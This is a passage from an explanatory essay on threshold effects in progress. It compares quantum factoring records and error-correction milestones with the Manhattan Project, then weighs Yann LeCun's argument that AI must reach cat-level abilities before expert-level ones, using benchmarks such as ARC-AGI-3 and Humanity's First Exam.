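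Others make the same point more briefly. Hackaday's *Why Haven’t Quantum Computers Factored 21 Yet?* (2026) told readers who worry about encryption that quantum computers cannot yet factor 21 without cheating. A reader signing as Raoul Ohio, commenting on Aaronson's *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* (April 2026), estimated that each new composite number takes about five years of worldwide work. He offered to bet $10 that nobody would have factored 100 on a quantum computer by 2426.

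The sceptics are mostly right about the record. Craig Gidney, who works on quantum computing at Google, agrees that nobody has properly factored 21 with a quantum computer. He does not count the experiments that claim to have done it, because their circuit designers already had information equivalent to the factors. *Demonstration of a Logical Architecture Uniting Motion and In-Place Entanglement* (2025) acknowledges this about its own simplified run of Shor's algorithm and says such versions cannot scale. In August 2026, *Demonstrating advantages of dynamic quantum circuits on a hybrid superconducting qubit-cavity processor* reported a faithful run that used no such knowledge, but only for the number 15.

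### Why 21 is a hundred times harder than 15

Shor's algorithm turns the problem of factoring a number *N* into a search for a repeating pattern. *Practical Challenges in Executing Shor's Algorithm on Existing Quantum Platforms* (2025) describes three steps. The first is to pick a number *a* that has no factor in common with *N*. The second is to find the period *r*, the number of times one must multiply by *a* before the remainder after division by *N* returns to 1. The third, if *r* is even, is to look for factors that *N* shares with *a*^(*r*/2) − 1 and *a*^(*r*/2) + 1. In a few cases this fails, and one starts again with another *a*.

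For 15 with *a* = 2, the remainders are 2, 4, 8, 1, so the period is 4. The factors are 2² − 1 = 3 and 2² + 1 = 5. For 21, the remainders are 2, 4, 8, 16, 11, 1, so the period is 6. One factor is 2³ − 1 = 7, and 2³ + 1 = 9 shares the other factor, 3, with 21. On paper, the second calculation is hardly longer than the first.

On a quantum computer, factoring the number 21 takes a much larger circuit than factoring 15. Gidney (2025), in *Why haven't quantum computers factored 21 yet?*, counted the entangling gates, which link two qubits and are usually the most error-prone operations. The circuit that factored 15 in 2001 used 21 of these gates, while a well-optimised circuit for factoring 21 needs 2,405. When Gidney asks people to guess the difference, they tend to say the second circuit is 25% larger, or perhaps twice as large.

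Only the second step of Shor's algorithm needs quantum hardware, and nearly all of that step's computation is a series of multiplications. The circuit multiplies by *a*, then by *a*², *a*⁴, *a*⁸ and so on, keeping only the remainder after dividing by *N* each time. It needs two multiplications for each bit of *N*, so eight for 15 and ten for 21.

| | Factoring 15 | Factoring 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers to multiply by | 2, 4, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2, 4, 16, 4, 16, 4, 16, 4, 16, 4 |
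| Multiplications left after the easy ones | 1 | 9 |
| Entangling gates | 21 | 2,405 |

Multiplying by 1 does nothing, so six of the eight multiplications for 15 require no operations. The first multiplication in both circuits requires very few, because its input is always 1. That leaves one full multiplication for 15 and nine for 21.

The one multiplication that remains for 15 also needs unusually few gates. Because 15 is one less than a power of two, doubling a number and taking the remainder after dividing by 15 moves each of its four binary digits one place to the left, with the first digit wrapping round to the end. For example, doubling 9 (1001 in binary) gives 18, which leaves a remainder of 3 (0011). Multiplying by 4 moves the digits two places, which a circuit can do by swapping two pairs of qubits. Nothing like this works for 21. The best circuit Gidney knows for multiplying by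 4 in that case uses 41 Toffoli gates, which are three-qubit operations equivalent to six entangling gates each. Nine such multiplications take 369 Toffoli gates, or 2,214 entangling gates, and 191 simpler gates make up the rest of the 2,405.

These shortcuts exist for 15 whatever value of *a* the experimenter picks. Gidney also thinks his circuit for 21 is better optimised than circuits for large numbers are likely to be, and that in a fairer comparison, factoring 21 would take about 500 times as much computation as factoring 15.

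Roughly, if each gate fails 1% of the time, a run of 21 gates has an 81% chance of finishing without an error, while a run of 2,405 gates has about three chances in a hundred billion. If each gate fails 0.1% of the time, the chances rise to 98% and 9%. So poor hardware could factor 15, but even much better hardware might not be able to factor the number 21.

The number of gates Shor's algorithm needs grows only polynomially with the length of the number being factored, which is why people worry about it. The jump in gates between 15 and 21 comes from 15 being exceptionally easy, and it does not repeat at every later step. Some sceptics cite Gidney's post as support. Hackaday wrongly took it to show that the number of gates grows exponentially, and a commenter on Schneier's *possible new result in quantum factorization* (2026) linked to it as a reminder of how slow progress is.

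Factoring 21 is a smaller instance of breaking RSA. The smallest instance was solved far too early to mean much, and we should expect a long gap after it, although people naturally assume that smaller instances are solved in order of size, at a steady pace.

### Two calculations with a threshold

The arithmetic of 15 and 21 explains one gap in the record, but small factorings are a poor guide for a more general reason. The final success depends on a *threshold*, a value of a component measure below which success does not occur and above which it can grow quickly.

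The classic example is a nuclear chain reaction. A free neutron can split a uranium nucleus, which releases more neutrons, and these can split further nuclei. The multiplication factor *k* is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation. Suppose there are a million neutrons at the start. If *k* is 0.99, about 43 remain after 1,000 generations (a million times 0.99^1000). If *k* is 1.01, there are about 21 billion. A 2% difference in *k* changes the result by a factor of nearly 500 million.

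Quantum error correction has a threshold too. It spreads the information of one *logical qubit* over many physical qubits, so that the machine can repeatedly check for errors and repair them. The extra qubits also introduce extra errors, so the method helps only if the physical parts are good enough to begin with. The size of the code is given by its distance *d*. A code of distance 25 can repair any 12 errors that occur together, so it takes at least 13 to defeat it. In general it takes (*d* + 1)/2, and this number is the exponent in the usual approximation:

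logical error rate ≈ A × (*p* / *p*_th)^((*d* + 1)/2)

Here *p* is the error rate of the physical operations, *p*_th is its threshold value, and A is a constant that depends on the code and the machine. The method works only if *p* is below *p*_th.

With a threshold of 1% and a distance of 25, a *p* of 0.5% gives a ratio of one half, and one half to the 13th power is about 1 in 8,000. If *p* is 0.1%, the ratio is one tenth, and the result is 1 in 10 trillion. Making the parts five times better therefore makes the logical qubit more than a billion times better. With A set at 0.1 for illustration, the logical qubit would lose its information about once in 80,000 rounds of checking when *p* is 0.5%, and about once in 100 trillion when *p* is 0.1%. If *p* were 1.1%, however, every increase in code size would make the logical qubit worse.

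Experimenters have seen this kind of growth in a simpler task. Gidney (2025), in *Quantum Error Correction goes FOOM*, lists how long one research group, now at Google, could preserve an ordinary bit, a 0 or a 1, on quantum hardware. The bit's half-life was about 100 microseconds in 2014, 3 milliseconds in 2021, 300 milliseconds in 2023 and two hours in 2024. Preserving a qubit is harder because the code must also correct a second kind of error, but based on the same formula, Gidney expects a long lull and then a sudden rise there too.

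Gidney applied this to factoring in a forum exchange with a user called xscott, where he posted as Strilanc. xscott would not accept any breakthrough until a quantum computer could factor products of primes more than a few bits long. Gidney answered that if the number of qubits doubled every year, the largest number factored would not grow for about eight years. Its length would then double each year, and RSA-2048 would be broken after about fifteen years in all. In the notation of the previous section, *r* for any respectable factoring record stays close to zero during those eight years even if the forecast is exactly right, so the lack of a record in that period is very weak evidence against the forecast.

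### Asking for a small nuclear explosion

Aaronson gave the best-known version of this reply in April 2026, in answer to the reader who had offered the $10 bet. Aaronson wrote that, to anyone who understands error correction, asking when someone will factor 35 with Shor's algorithm is like asking the physicists of the Manhattan Project in 1943 when they would produce "at least a small nuclear explosion". Below a critical mass, too many neutrons escape through the surface of the uranium to sustain a chain reaction, so half that mass produces no explosion.

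He also suggested questions that a better-informed critic might have asked in 1943. How much uranium-235 and plutonium have you made so far? What is your current estimate of the critical mass? How much will you make each month once the plants at Hanford and Oak Ridge are running at full scale? For quantum computers, the matching questions are about the accuracy of two-qubit gates, the threshold, and the *overhead*, meaning how many physical qubits each logical qubit needs. A sceptic can follow these component measures year by year.

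The uranium project shows that such questions can have useful answers long before the final success. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account of the project, the physicist Henry Smyth wrote that its success depended entirely on *k*. A chain reaction would work if and only if a practical arrangement of uranium and graphite could bring *k* above 1.

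Enrico Fermi's team measured *k* in piles of graphite and uranium that were much too small to sustain a reaction. They put a neutron source near the bottom of a pile and measured how quickly the neutrons thinned out with height. From that rate they calculated what *k* would be in an infinitely large pile of the same design, from which no neutrons could escape.

| Date | Uranium used | *k* for an infinite pile |
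|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1941 | Oxide with 2–5% impurities | about 0.87 |
| May 1942 | Oxide with under 1% impurities | about 0.98 |
| July 1942 | Highly purified oxide | 1.007 |
| Late 1942 | Purified oxide, in two grades of graphite | 1.03 and 1.04 |
| Late 1942 | Metal | 1.07 |

The first self-sustaining reaction came on 2 December 1942. Fermi wrote, in an account reproduced by the Nuclear Museum, that his colleagues had by then built and tested thirty piles too small to sustain a reaction. A critic who demanded a small chain reaction would have counted all thirty as failures, even though the measurements of *k* showed steady progress.

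When Fermi reported 0.87, everyone agreed that purer materials and better designs would raise the figure, but according to Smyth nobody could say with certainty that it would pass 1. The evidence that a reactor would work became much stronger when the figure passed 1 in July 1942, five months before the reactor ran.

The team also tested the theory they used to predict the large pile's behaviour from the small ones. Smyth describes how they built piles of the same design in different sizes to see whether the calculated *k* came out the same. While assembling the reactor itself, they plotted a quantity that had to fall to zero when the pile became critical, and extended the line to predict which layer of graphite would be the last one needed. If the theory had been badly wrong, the line would have levelled off. The pile became critical at three quarters of the height that the most cautious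 estimates required, and Smyth concluded that the values of *k* from the small piles were slightly too low. After losses through its surface, the reactor had a multiplication factor of only about 1.0006, and at first it produced half a watt.

### The same measures for quantum computers in late 2026

Aaronson (2024), in *Quantum Computing*, recalled that in the late 1990s a two-qubit gate that worked half the time would have merited a paper in *Science* or *Nature*. Accuracy then rose to 90%, 95% and 99%, and by 2024 several groups had reported 99.9%. Quantinuum's 98-qubit Helios, one of the best machines today, uses electrically charged barium atoms as qubits. *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (2026) puts the typical error rate of its two-qubit gates at about 0.08%. Moving the atoms adds errors of similar size.

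In October 2026, Lavasani, Reed and colleagues tested whether larger codes on Helios give better logical qubits, as the formula predicts (*Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*). They stored a logical qubit, checked it for errors 20 times, read it out and counted how often the result was wrong.

| Distance | Physical qubits | Runs | Failures | Errors per million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
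| 3 | 13 | 15,840 | 178 | 550 |
| 5 | 37 | 21,600 | 17 | 38 |
| 7 | 73 | 29,000 | 3 | 5 |

Each increase in distance cut the error rate by a factor of about 12 on average, so the physical errors were around one twelfth of the threshold. The last row depends on only three failures, so the true rate could easily be 3 or 9 per million. Even so, that is far below the roughly 772 errors per million rounds that Google's Willow chip had in comparable tests, according to Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'*. Willow, which uses superconducting circuits, also improves as its codes get larger. Harvard Gazette's *A potential quantum leap* (2025) reported that a third kind of machine, with 448 neutral atoms held by lasers, has also corrected errors below the threshold. Three such different technologies are unlikely to share the same experimental mistake.

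Storing information is easier than computing with it. For simple operations on two logical qubits, Lavasani and colleagues measured about 70 errors per million at distance 5. They could not try distance 7 because Helios has too few qubits. They also worked out the corrections after the experiment, but a long calculation would need them while it was running. The physicist Steven Flammia told *New Scientist* that it remains to be seen whether error rates stay this low in more complex operations, according to The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026).

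Other experiments have gone further with computation. In July 2026 IBM and the University of Chicago announced a calculation on 70 logical qubits with 2,415 two-qubit operations and error rates ten times lower than those of the physical hardware. Gidney's circuit for factoring 21 happens to have almost exactly the same number of entangling gates. The comparison is loose, since that circuit would need several times as many of the gates that are hardest to protect from errors, but it suggests that factoring 21 is no longer very far away.

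Meanwhile, estimates of how many qubits a machine would need to break RSA have fallen. Quanta Magazine's *New Advances Bring the Era of Quantum Computers Closer Than Ever* reports a drop from billions in the early days to 20 million in 2019 and under a million in 2025. In April 2026, a group at the California Institute of Technology estimated that 100,000 atoms could do it in three months. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, from October, estimates 22,593 qubits and 3.14 days, using a type of qubit that suppresses one of the two kinds of error by itself.

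These estimates are calculations about machines that nobody has built. One sceptical reader of Aaronson's April post fairly complained that the new papers demonstrated no new experimental capability. The Princeton physicist Jeff Thompson told Quanta Magazine that the California group had made aggressive assumptions about speed. Lower requirements make the goal easier to reach if the assumptions hold, but the experiments on Helios are better evidence that the underlying method works.

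### How small could the explosion be?

A reader called A. Karhukainen responded to the nuclear comparison by asking Aaronson how large the smallest possible explosion is, if a tiny one is impossible. That is, how long is the shortest number that it would make sense to factor with error-corrected qubits? Karhukainen also complained that the latest papers were as if the Wright brothers had only written about what they could do with a light enough engine, and then asked for more money.

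The nuclear comparison is not exact. Physics rules out a chain reaction in a very small lump of uranium, but it doesn't rule out factoring a small number on error-corrected qubits. Nobody has yet run Shor's algorithm on a fault-tolerant quantum computer, meaning one that corrects errors reliably throughout the calculation. Aaronson told a reader that once someone does that for 15, doing it for a 2,048-bit number should "merely" be a matter of scaling up.

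So the success does have a small version, but it comes late. The experiment would factor 15, as in 2001, but it would test something quite different. Given Gidney's arithmetic, factoring 21 or 35 would be more convincing, because a team that factors 15 can still use all of that number's shortcuts. The word "merely" also understates the engineering required. Helios has 98 physical qubits, and Robin Blume-Kohout of Sandia National Laboratories, who did not work on the Helios experiment, told reporters that a scaled-up version could become useful with fewer than a million.

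### Kalai's wall

Gil Kalai, a mathematician at Reichman University and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, has a more serious objection than that the factored numbers are small. He predicts that the component measures will stop improving before they are good enough, so the theory that links them to the final success will never apply. Yuval Boger, an executive at the quantum computing company QuEra, interviewed him about this objection in April 2026.

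The first of Kalai's two arguments concerns correlated errors. Error correction works well when errors are largely independent, because many qubits are then very unlikely to fail together. In the example above, a code of distance 25 needed 13 errors at once before it failed. Kalai conjectures that entangled qubits tend to fail together, in bursts that would cause the code to fail far more often than the formula predicts. He calls this conjecture fairly speculative and says it should not change what people already believe until experimenters have tested it.

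His second argument uses the standard assumptions about noise. With Guy Kindler, he argued that quantum computers without error correction can only produce results that ordinary computers can easily simulate, so they cannot achieve *quantum supremacy*, which means performing a calculation that ordinary machines can't. He thinks good error correction needs even lower noise than quantum supremacy does, so he expects efforts to reduce gate errors to "hit a wall" before reaching that level.

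Kalai accepts that this argument makes a prediction that could fail. He told Boger that Google's 2019 claim of quantum supremacy would directly refute his conjecture if it stood. He and his colleagues have examined that experiment closely and consider it inconclusive. He called the error-correction results he had seen by April progress worth studying, but not yet strong enough to refute either argument.

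The results since then make his position harder to defend. Lavasani and colleagues found that signs of error in the Helios data were correlated only within a round of checking or between adjacent rounds. That does not directly test Kalai's conjecture about pairs of entangled qubits, but frequent bursts of errors would probably have stopped the error rate from falling twelvefold at each step. IBM and Chicago also claim that their July experiment achieved a result beyond the practical reach of ordinary computers, with a way to verify how accurately the machine ran. Kalai would no doubt want outsiders to examine that experiment as carefully as he examined Google's.

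In 2024 Aaronson repeated a long-standing challenge to Kalai's position, asking what kind of noise would ruin every large quantum computer and still allow large ordinary computers to work. Kalai's answer to Boger was that very noisy quantum systems can still support the simple error correction that ordinary computers need. This explains how both things could be true but doesn't show that they are.

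### What present experiments could miss

Gidney expects quantum computers to succeed, but he has given the sceptics one of their better arguments. In December 2025, Aaronson wrote in the comments on his post *More on whether useful quantum computing is “imminent”* that circuits with several thousand operations had shown no hint of anything unexpected. Gidney cautioned that, if there is something unexpected to find, present experiments were not particularly likely to have caught it.

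His example came from Google's hardware. In tests that protected an ordinary bit, the error rate did not fall below about one in a million, however large the code was. The researchers attributed this limit to rare high-energy events such as cosmic rays, which can disturb many qubits at once. They redesigned the chip and lowered this minimum to about one in ten billion. But in the same study, the chip's full quantum code had about one error per thousand rounds, so a problem that occurs once in a million rounds is almost impossible to notice among the ordinary errors.

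The Helios experiment has lower noise, but it too is short. At distance 7 it covered 29,000 runs of 20 rounds, or 580,000 rounds. An event that ruined the logical qubit once in a million rounds would more likely than not have been absent. The California group's design checks for errors every millisecond, which is more than 86 million rounds a day. The same event would occur dozens of times a day, in a calculation that might last days or months.

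For this reason, Gidney does not intend to declare victory over Kalai until a logical qubit makes only about one error in a trillion basic operations. At that level, expected errors would be so rare that unexpected ones would stand out. He put the chance of at least one group getting there before 2030 at better than 90%. The physicist Mark Saffman wanted a more immediate milestone, telling Quanta Magazine he would like to see a million rounds of error correction on 100 or 1,000 qubits.

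### What a threshold claimant still owes

The threshold reply is legitimate, but people whose project is getting nowhere can use it too. They can claim that success will come all at once and that asking for a smaller success shows ignorance. Critics who give up one unsuitable milestone should therefore ask for three other things.

People assessing the claim should first ask for an existing component measure that outsiders can follow. Fermi's team could track *k*, and quantum engineers can track the error rates of gates and logical qubits. An estimate of how many qubits a future machine would need is useful for planning, but it doesn't show that anyone is getting closer to building one.

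The claimant also needs a theory that links this measure to the final success, and a way to test the theory that does not depend on that success. Without a tested theory, the measure can improve for decades without bringing the goal any closer. Fermi's colleagues compared piles of different sizes. Lavasani and colleagues similarly compared codes of three sizes, but three points, one based on three failures, do not guarantee that the trend continues to distance 25.

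Finally, a claim needs a point at which its failure would show. Gutmann's comparison with string theory fails here, because the theory of quantum error correction makes testable predictions. If errors on a machine like Helios keep falling twelvefold, distance 9 should give about 4 errors in 10 million rounds and distance 11 about 4 in 100 million. If the rate instead stayed near one in a million while the codes grew, it would be natural to suspect something like Kalai's wall. A short stall would not prove it, since Google's engineers have already found and removed one such floor. Supporters could keep saying that the next repair would work, but a date limits how long they can say so. Gidney gives a chance above 90% of reaching one error in a trillion before 2030, so failure by then would have a likelihood ratio of roughly 0.1 or less against the picture behind his forecast. That would be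 about as damaging as the open claimant's missing step in the previous section.

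## Whether AI must match a cat or a child before it matches an expert

People who doubt that very capable AI is near also ask for smaller successes first, often matching things that animals and children can do. The best-known version comes from Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. He left Meta after twelve years to found AMI Labs, which is trying to build a different kind of AI.

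### LeCun's cat argument

In February 2023 LeCun wrote on Twitter that "we will have to reach Cat-Level & Dog-Level AI" before human-level AI, and that nobody was near that. Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024) reproduces the post. In May 2024 a researcher leaving OpenAI called for urgent work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. According to Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*, LeCun replied that people first needed some hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat.

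LeCun says a cat has a mental model of the physical world, lasting memory, some ability to reason and the ability to plan. He thinks large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, lack all of these. An LLM learns mainly by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of text.

In 2024 LeCun supported this by comparing sizes. A cat's brain has about 800 million neurons with some 2,000 connections each, or 1.6 trillion connections. The largest LLMs had about as many parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Since the models were as big as a cat's brain but less smart, LeCun concluded that they were missing something conceptually big. The comparison is shaky because, as Language Log points out, a connection between living neurons is far more complicated than a single parameter. The models may have been less smart just because they were effectively smaller than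 a cat's brain.

LeCun also compares LLMs with children, using figures reported in Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người*. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain 2 megabytes a second, the child has taken in roughly 100 terabytes. A typical LLM trains on about 60 terabytes of text, more than anyone could read in a lifetime. LeCun infers that children learn how the world works by watching it, and that more text will not replace this. But counting bytes can't establish that, because most of what a child sees is almost identical to what the child saw a moment before.

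LeCun's position has hardly changed. In 2026 he grants that LLMs are superhuman at translation and some coding, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, but he sees no path through them to human-level intelligence. In July he told the RAISE Summit in Paris that LLMs are essentially useless for real signals such as video or factory sensors, and that machines cannot yet do what a ten-year-old can (French Tech Journal, *LeCun at RAISE*, 2026). In a September lecture, he cited these limits to reject the idea that such systems could endanger humanity, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). He still expects machines to match people in every domain eventually, as he says in *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google.

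### What the argument assumes

LeCun's two posts together amount to this argument:

1. Cats understand the physical world, remember and plan better than any AI system does.
2. AI will reach the level of a cat before it reaches the level of a human expert.
3. So expert-level AI is not near.
4. Nobody needs to work urgently on controlling such systems until they are near.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that cat-level AI comes first. That would follow if tasks had a single order of difficulty, shared by animals, people and machines. An improving machine would then match a cat first, then a child, and later an expert.

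The phrase "human-level" makes it look more certain than it is that AI must match a cat first. If it means being able to do everything people can do, then a human-level system must understand the physical world, because people do. The claim that a system is human-level then nearly implies that it has a cat's abilities, but not that it gained them first. They could come last, years after the same system had overtaken every mathematician and programmer. The departing OpenAI researcher was worried about systems much smarter than us, and a system could be smarter in many dangerous ways while still lacking some of a cat's physical abilities.

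LeCun does not believe that intelligence can be ranked on a single scale. He told Manyika that human intelligence is specialised, which is why a $30 gadget can beat most people at chess. Science fiction writers once imagined testing a robot's intelligence by asking it to solve a symbolic integral, a standard exercise in university calculus. LeCun notes that this is hard for people but not very hard computationally. If he is right about integrals, he needs some reason other than a single scale to think that AI must match a cat before it matches an expert.

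### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec described the problem with the ladder in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Computers could already play draughts or pass intelligence tests as well as an adult, but nobody could give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. *Moravec's paradox* is the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa.

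Moravec explained this by evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has given them large, efficient brain circuits that do these tasks without conscious effort. Abstract reasoning is far more recent (algebra is only a few thousand years old), so people do it slowly, with brains that evolved for other things. How hard a task feels depends on how well evolution prepared us for it, and this can differ greatly from how much computation the task takes. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers on paper takes about a hundred small multiplications, and most people would need several minutes. Recognising a mug in a photograph can take a neural network billions of operations, but a person does it at a glance.

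The paradox is a good reason to reject a single order of difficulty, but reversing the order so that perception always comes last doesn't work either. Neural networks transformed speech recognition around 2011 and image recognition from about 2013, long before any neural network proved a research-level theorem.

For today's methods, the supply of training data and the ease of checking an answer probably predict difficulty better than how long ago a skill evolved. As LeCun explains to Manyika, an LLM can assign a probability to every possible next word because there are only so many words, but nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video. A computer can also check a program or a proof automatically, so a system can practise on millions of them and grade its own work, whereas practising with a dishwasher is slower and breaks plates.

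Current models seem to find the same tasks hard. *CogGym* (2026) gave AI models the tasks from published psychology experiments and measured how closely their judgments matched people's. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from rival companies, tended to do well and badly on the same experiments, and both fell far short of the best match that the human data would allow. The study attributes this pattern mostly to the tasks rather than to the individual models. But the two models have similar designs and learned from similar data, so a machine built differently might struggle with other tasks. Either way, another LLM's results are a better guide than a cat's to what an LLM will find hard.

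### Mugs, neon signs and the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The same month, Google researchers published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of questions that are easy for most people but on which the best models still make mistakes. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

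The exam has 544 questions in 20 categories, some with images and some with text only. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants. The researchers wanted to measure whether a model that gets a question right still gets it right when it tries again or when a detail changes. They tested 18 models.

| Score | Five best models |
|---|---|
| Right on a single try | 96% to 98% |
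| Families solved when several tries are allowed | 100% |
| Families solved consistently, across repeated tries and variants | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, had the best consistent score. Some smaller, cheaper models did far worse, and the gap between a model's score with several tries and its consistent score reached 80 percentage points.

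The best models can therefore answer these questions, but not reliably. Part of the drop to 86% is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four questions in a row right only 89% of the time. Unreliability is a different fault from being unable to count mugs, though it still matters a lot to anyone who wants to leave a model unsupervised.

The exam also doesn't measure how often models fail at easy questions in general, because the researchers chose questions that models had failed. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, in May or June 2026. The question also had to be simple and relatable, and a wrong answer had to look absurd. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but it would make any system look worse than it is on average. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam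 and a Kaggle hackathon* says that models improved significantly on the exam in the six months before its release.

Vision accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. That share depends partly on how many of the questions have images, but Kelly and colleagues also found that giving models more time to reason helped far less with vision than with text and symbols. If the models saw the images correctly but reasoned badly about them, extra reasoning should have helped more. So the errors probably start with misreading the image. This fits LeCun's view that LLMs handle symbols much better than the world.

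It does not fit the idea that a system must be able to count mugs before it can do number theory. All 18 models, including those from companies whose systems prove research-level theorems, fail some of these families. Miscounting mugs is therefore weak evidence against a claim that an AI system can prove theorems. It is about as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

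### The ARC-AGI puzzles

In 2025 sceptics had a test that seemed better, the ARC-AGI puzzles, which the researcher François Chollet designed to measure how well a system copes with problems it has never seen. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be to complete a pattern, or to let coloured blocks fall as if under gravity. It changes from puzzle to puzzle, so memorising old answers shouldn't help.

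When ARC-AGI-2, the second version, came out in March 2025, plain LLMs scored zero and the best reasoning models a few per cent on puzzles that ordinary people could solve. Many sceptics took this as a sign that the models mostly repeated patterns from their training, and that general AI would need a fundamentally new idea. At the end of that year, the winner of the ARC Prize competition scored only 24.03%.

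On 4 December 2026 the organisers announced that four teams had passed 85%, the score required for the grand prize. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% with open-source AI and no internet access, according to *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), the winning team's press release.

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and is closer to what LeCun asks for. It puts the system into small video games without instructions, so the system has to explore, work out the goal, build a model of how the game behaves and plan its moves. Scores were low at first, even for strong models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says the company was surprised in July that GPT-5.6 Sol did badly despite having solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks.

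Much of the trouble came from the test setup, which discarded the model's earlier reasoning between moves. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and condensed long histories instead of losing them, and the score tripled. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. With the new settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels.

The ARC Prize Foundation now reports scores for two setups. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other uses a "provider adapter" that also preserves the model's reasoning between moves.

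| Model | Standard setup | With adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The September figures are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December figures are from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Faisal also reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard setup with 81.2%. ARC Prize also found that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. The model wrote down the rules of each unfamiliar game in its own shorthand and used them to track the game and plan.

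The sceptics of 2025 were partly right, since a plain LLM was not enough. The best systems of 2026 also adapt to each puzzle as they work on it, or keep a record of what they have tried. But these additions took a year or two, and sceptics had used the low scores to argue that general AI was much further away. LeCun lists lasting memory among the things LLMs lack, and in this case engineers supplied much of it by changing the software around the model.

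High scores do not show that general AI has arrived, either. According to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*, the foundation itself says that a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 does not prove it. A small network can do well on the oldest version without any general knowledge. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes one that trained only on ARC puzzles, for about four hours on a single chip.

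LeCun can also reply that these games are made of symbols. Each grid has a limited number of squares and colours, so a model can describe it exactly in text, which it cannot do with a kitchen. ARC-AGI-3 is strong evidence that current systems can model an unfamiliar world and plan in it when that world is small and can be described exactly.

### Robots in factories and kitchens

LeCun's case is much stronger for robots. In July 2026 he said that no robot matches a rat's understanding of the physical world, according to tportal's *ChatGPT, Claude i Gemini nisu budućnost AI-a u robotima*, which relays a BBC report. Training robots to do chores such as ironing or loading a dishwasher safely has so far been difficult and expensive. Sceptics said much the same in 2025, and this still holds, unlike their reading of the ARC scores.

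Factories are easier for robots than homes, where objects and movements vary far more. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that in November 2026 Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. That is impressive for a live factory, but even if a household robot matched that rate, it would fumble one or two dishes a day if it handled forty.

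It is less clear that a missing kind of understanding holds household robots back. They also need good hands, a sense of touch and a price families can afford, and they must not hurt anyone. Nobody has as many recordings of household movements to train on as there is text on the internet. A robot might fail at ironing for any of these reasons, or because it lacks the understanding LeCun suspects is missing.

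LeCun's alternative has shown some promise. He wants AI to learn a simplified description of a scene that leaves out unpredictable details, and to use that description to predict the results of its actions. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* describes a system of this type, V-JEPA 2, which his colleagues at Meta tested in June 2025. It learned from more than a million hours of internet video and then from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then direct robot arms in two laboratories to pick up objects and put them down, without any training data from those laboratories. This is still far short of what a cat can do, and AMI Labs doesn't plan to start using its model until 2027, at first in industry. The lack of a cat-level system is therefore also a mark against LeCun's approach, if it is one against LLMs.

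### The missing component

The best version of LeCun's view is that some easy tasks and some hard ones depend on the same component, so a failure on the easy task can warn of a failure on the hard one. This version doesn't assume that abilities must come in a fixed order. The component he has in mind is the ability to predict the effects of an action from messy sensory information and to plan with those predictions. A plumber needs it when a pipe doesn't match the drawings, and so does a chemist whose apparatus starts to behave oddly, though a number theorist may hardly need it.

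This version is consistent with both the theorems and the absence of household robots. ARC-AGI-3 also gives it some support, since lacking one component, memory of earlier reasoning, had lowered scores across many different games. But the example is also awkward for LeCun, because adding that memory took new settings rather than a new kind of AI.

Researchers could test the idea by pairing an easy task, such as tidying an unfamiliar kitchen, with a hard one, such as repairing an unfamiliar machine or running an experiment in an unfamiliar laboratory. Each hard task should also have a desk version, in which a person describes the situation in words and carries out the system's instructions. If LeCun is right, systems that fail in the kitchen should do well on the desk version and badly when they have to rely on their own cameras and arms. Researchers could also use the desk version to judge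 how much that difference matters, since an AI that can direct a person can do a lot of expert work without a body.

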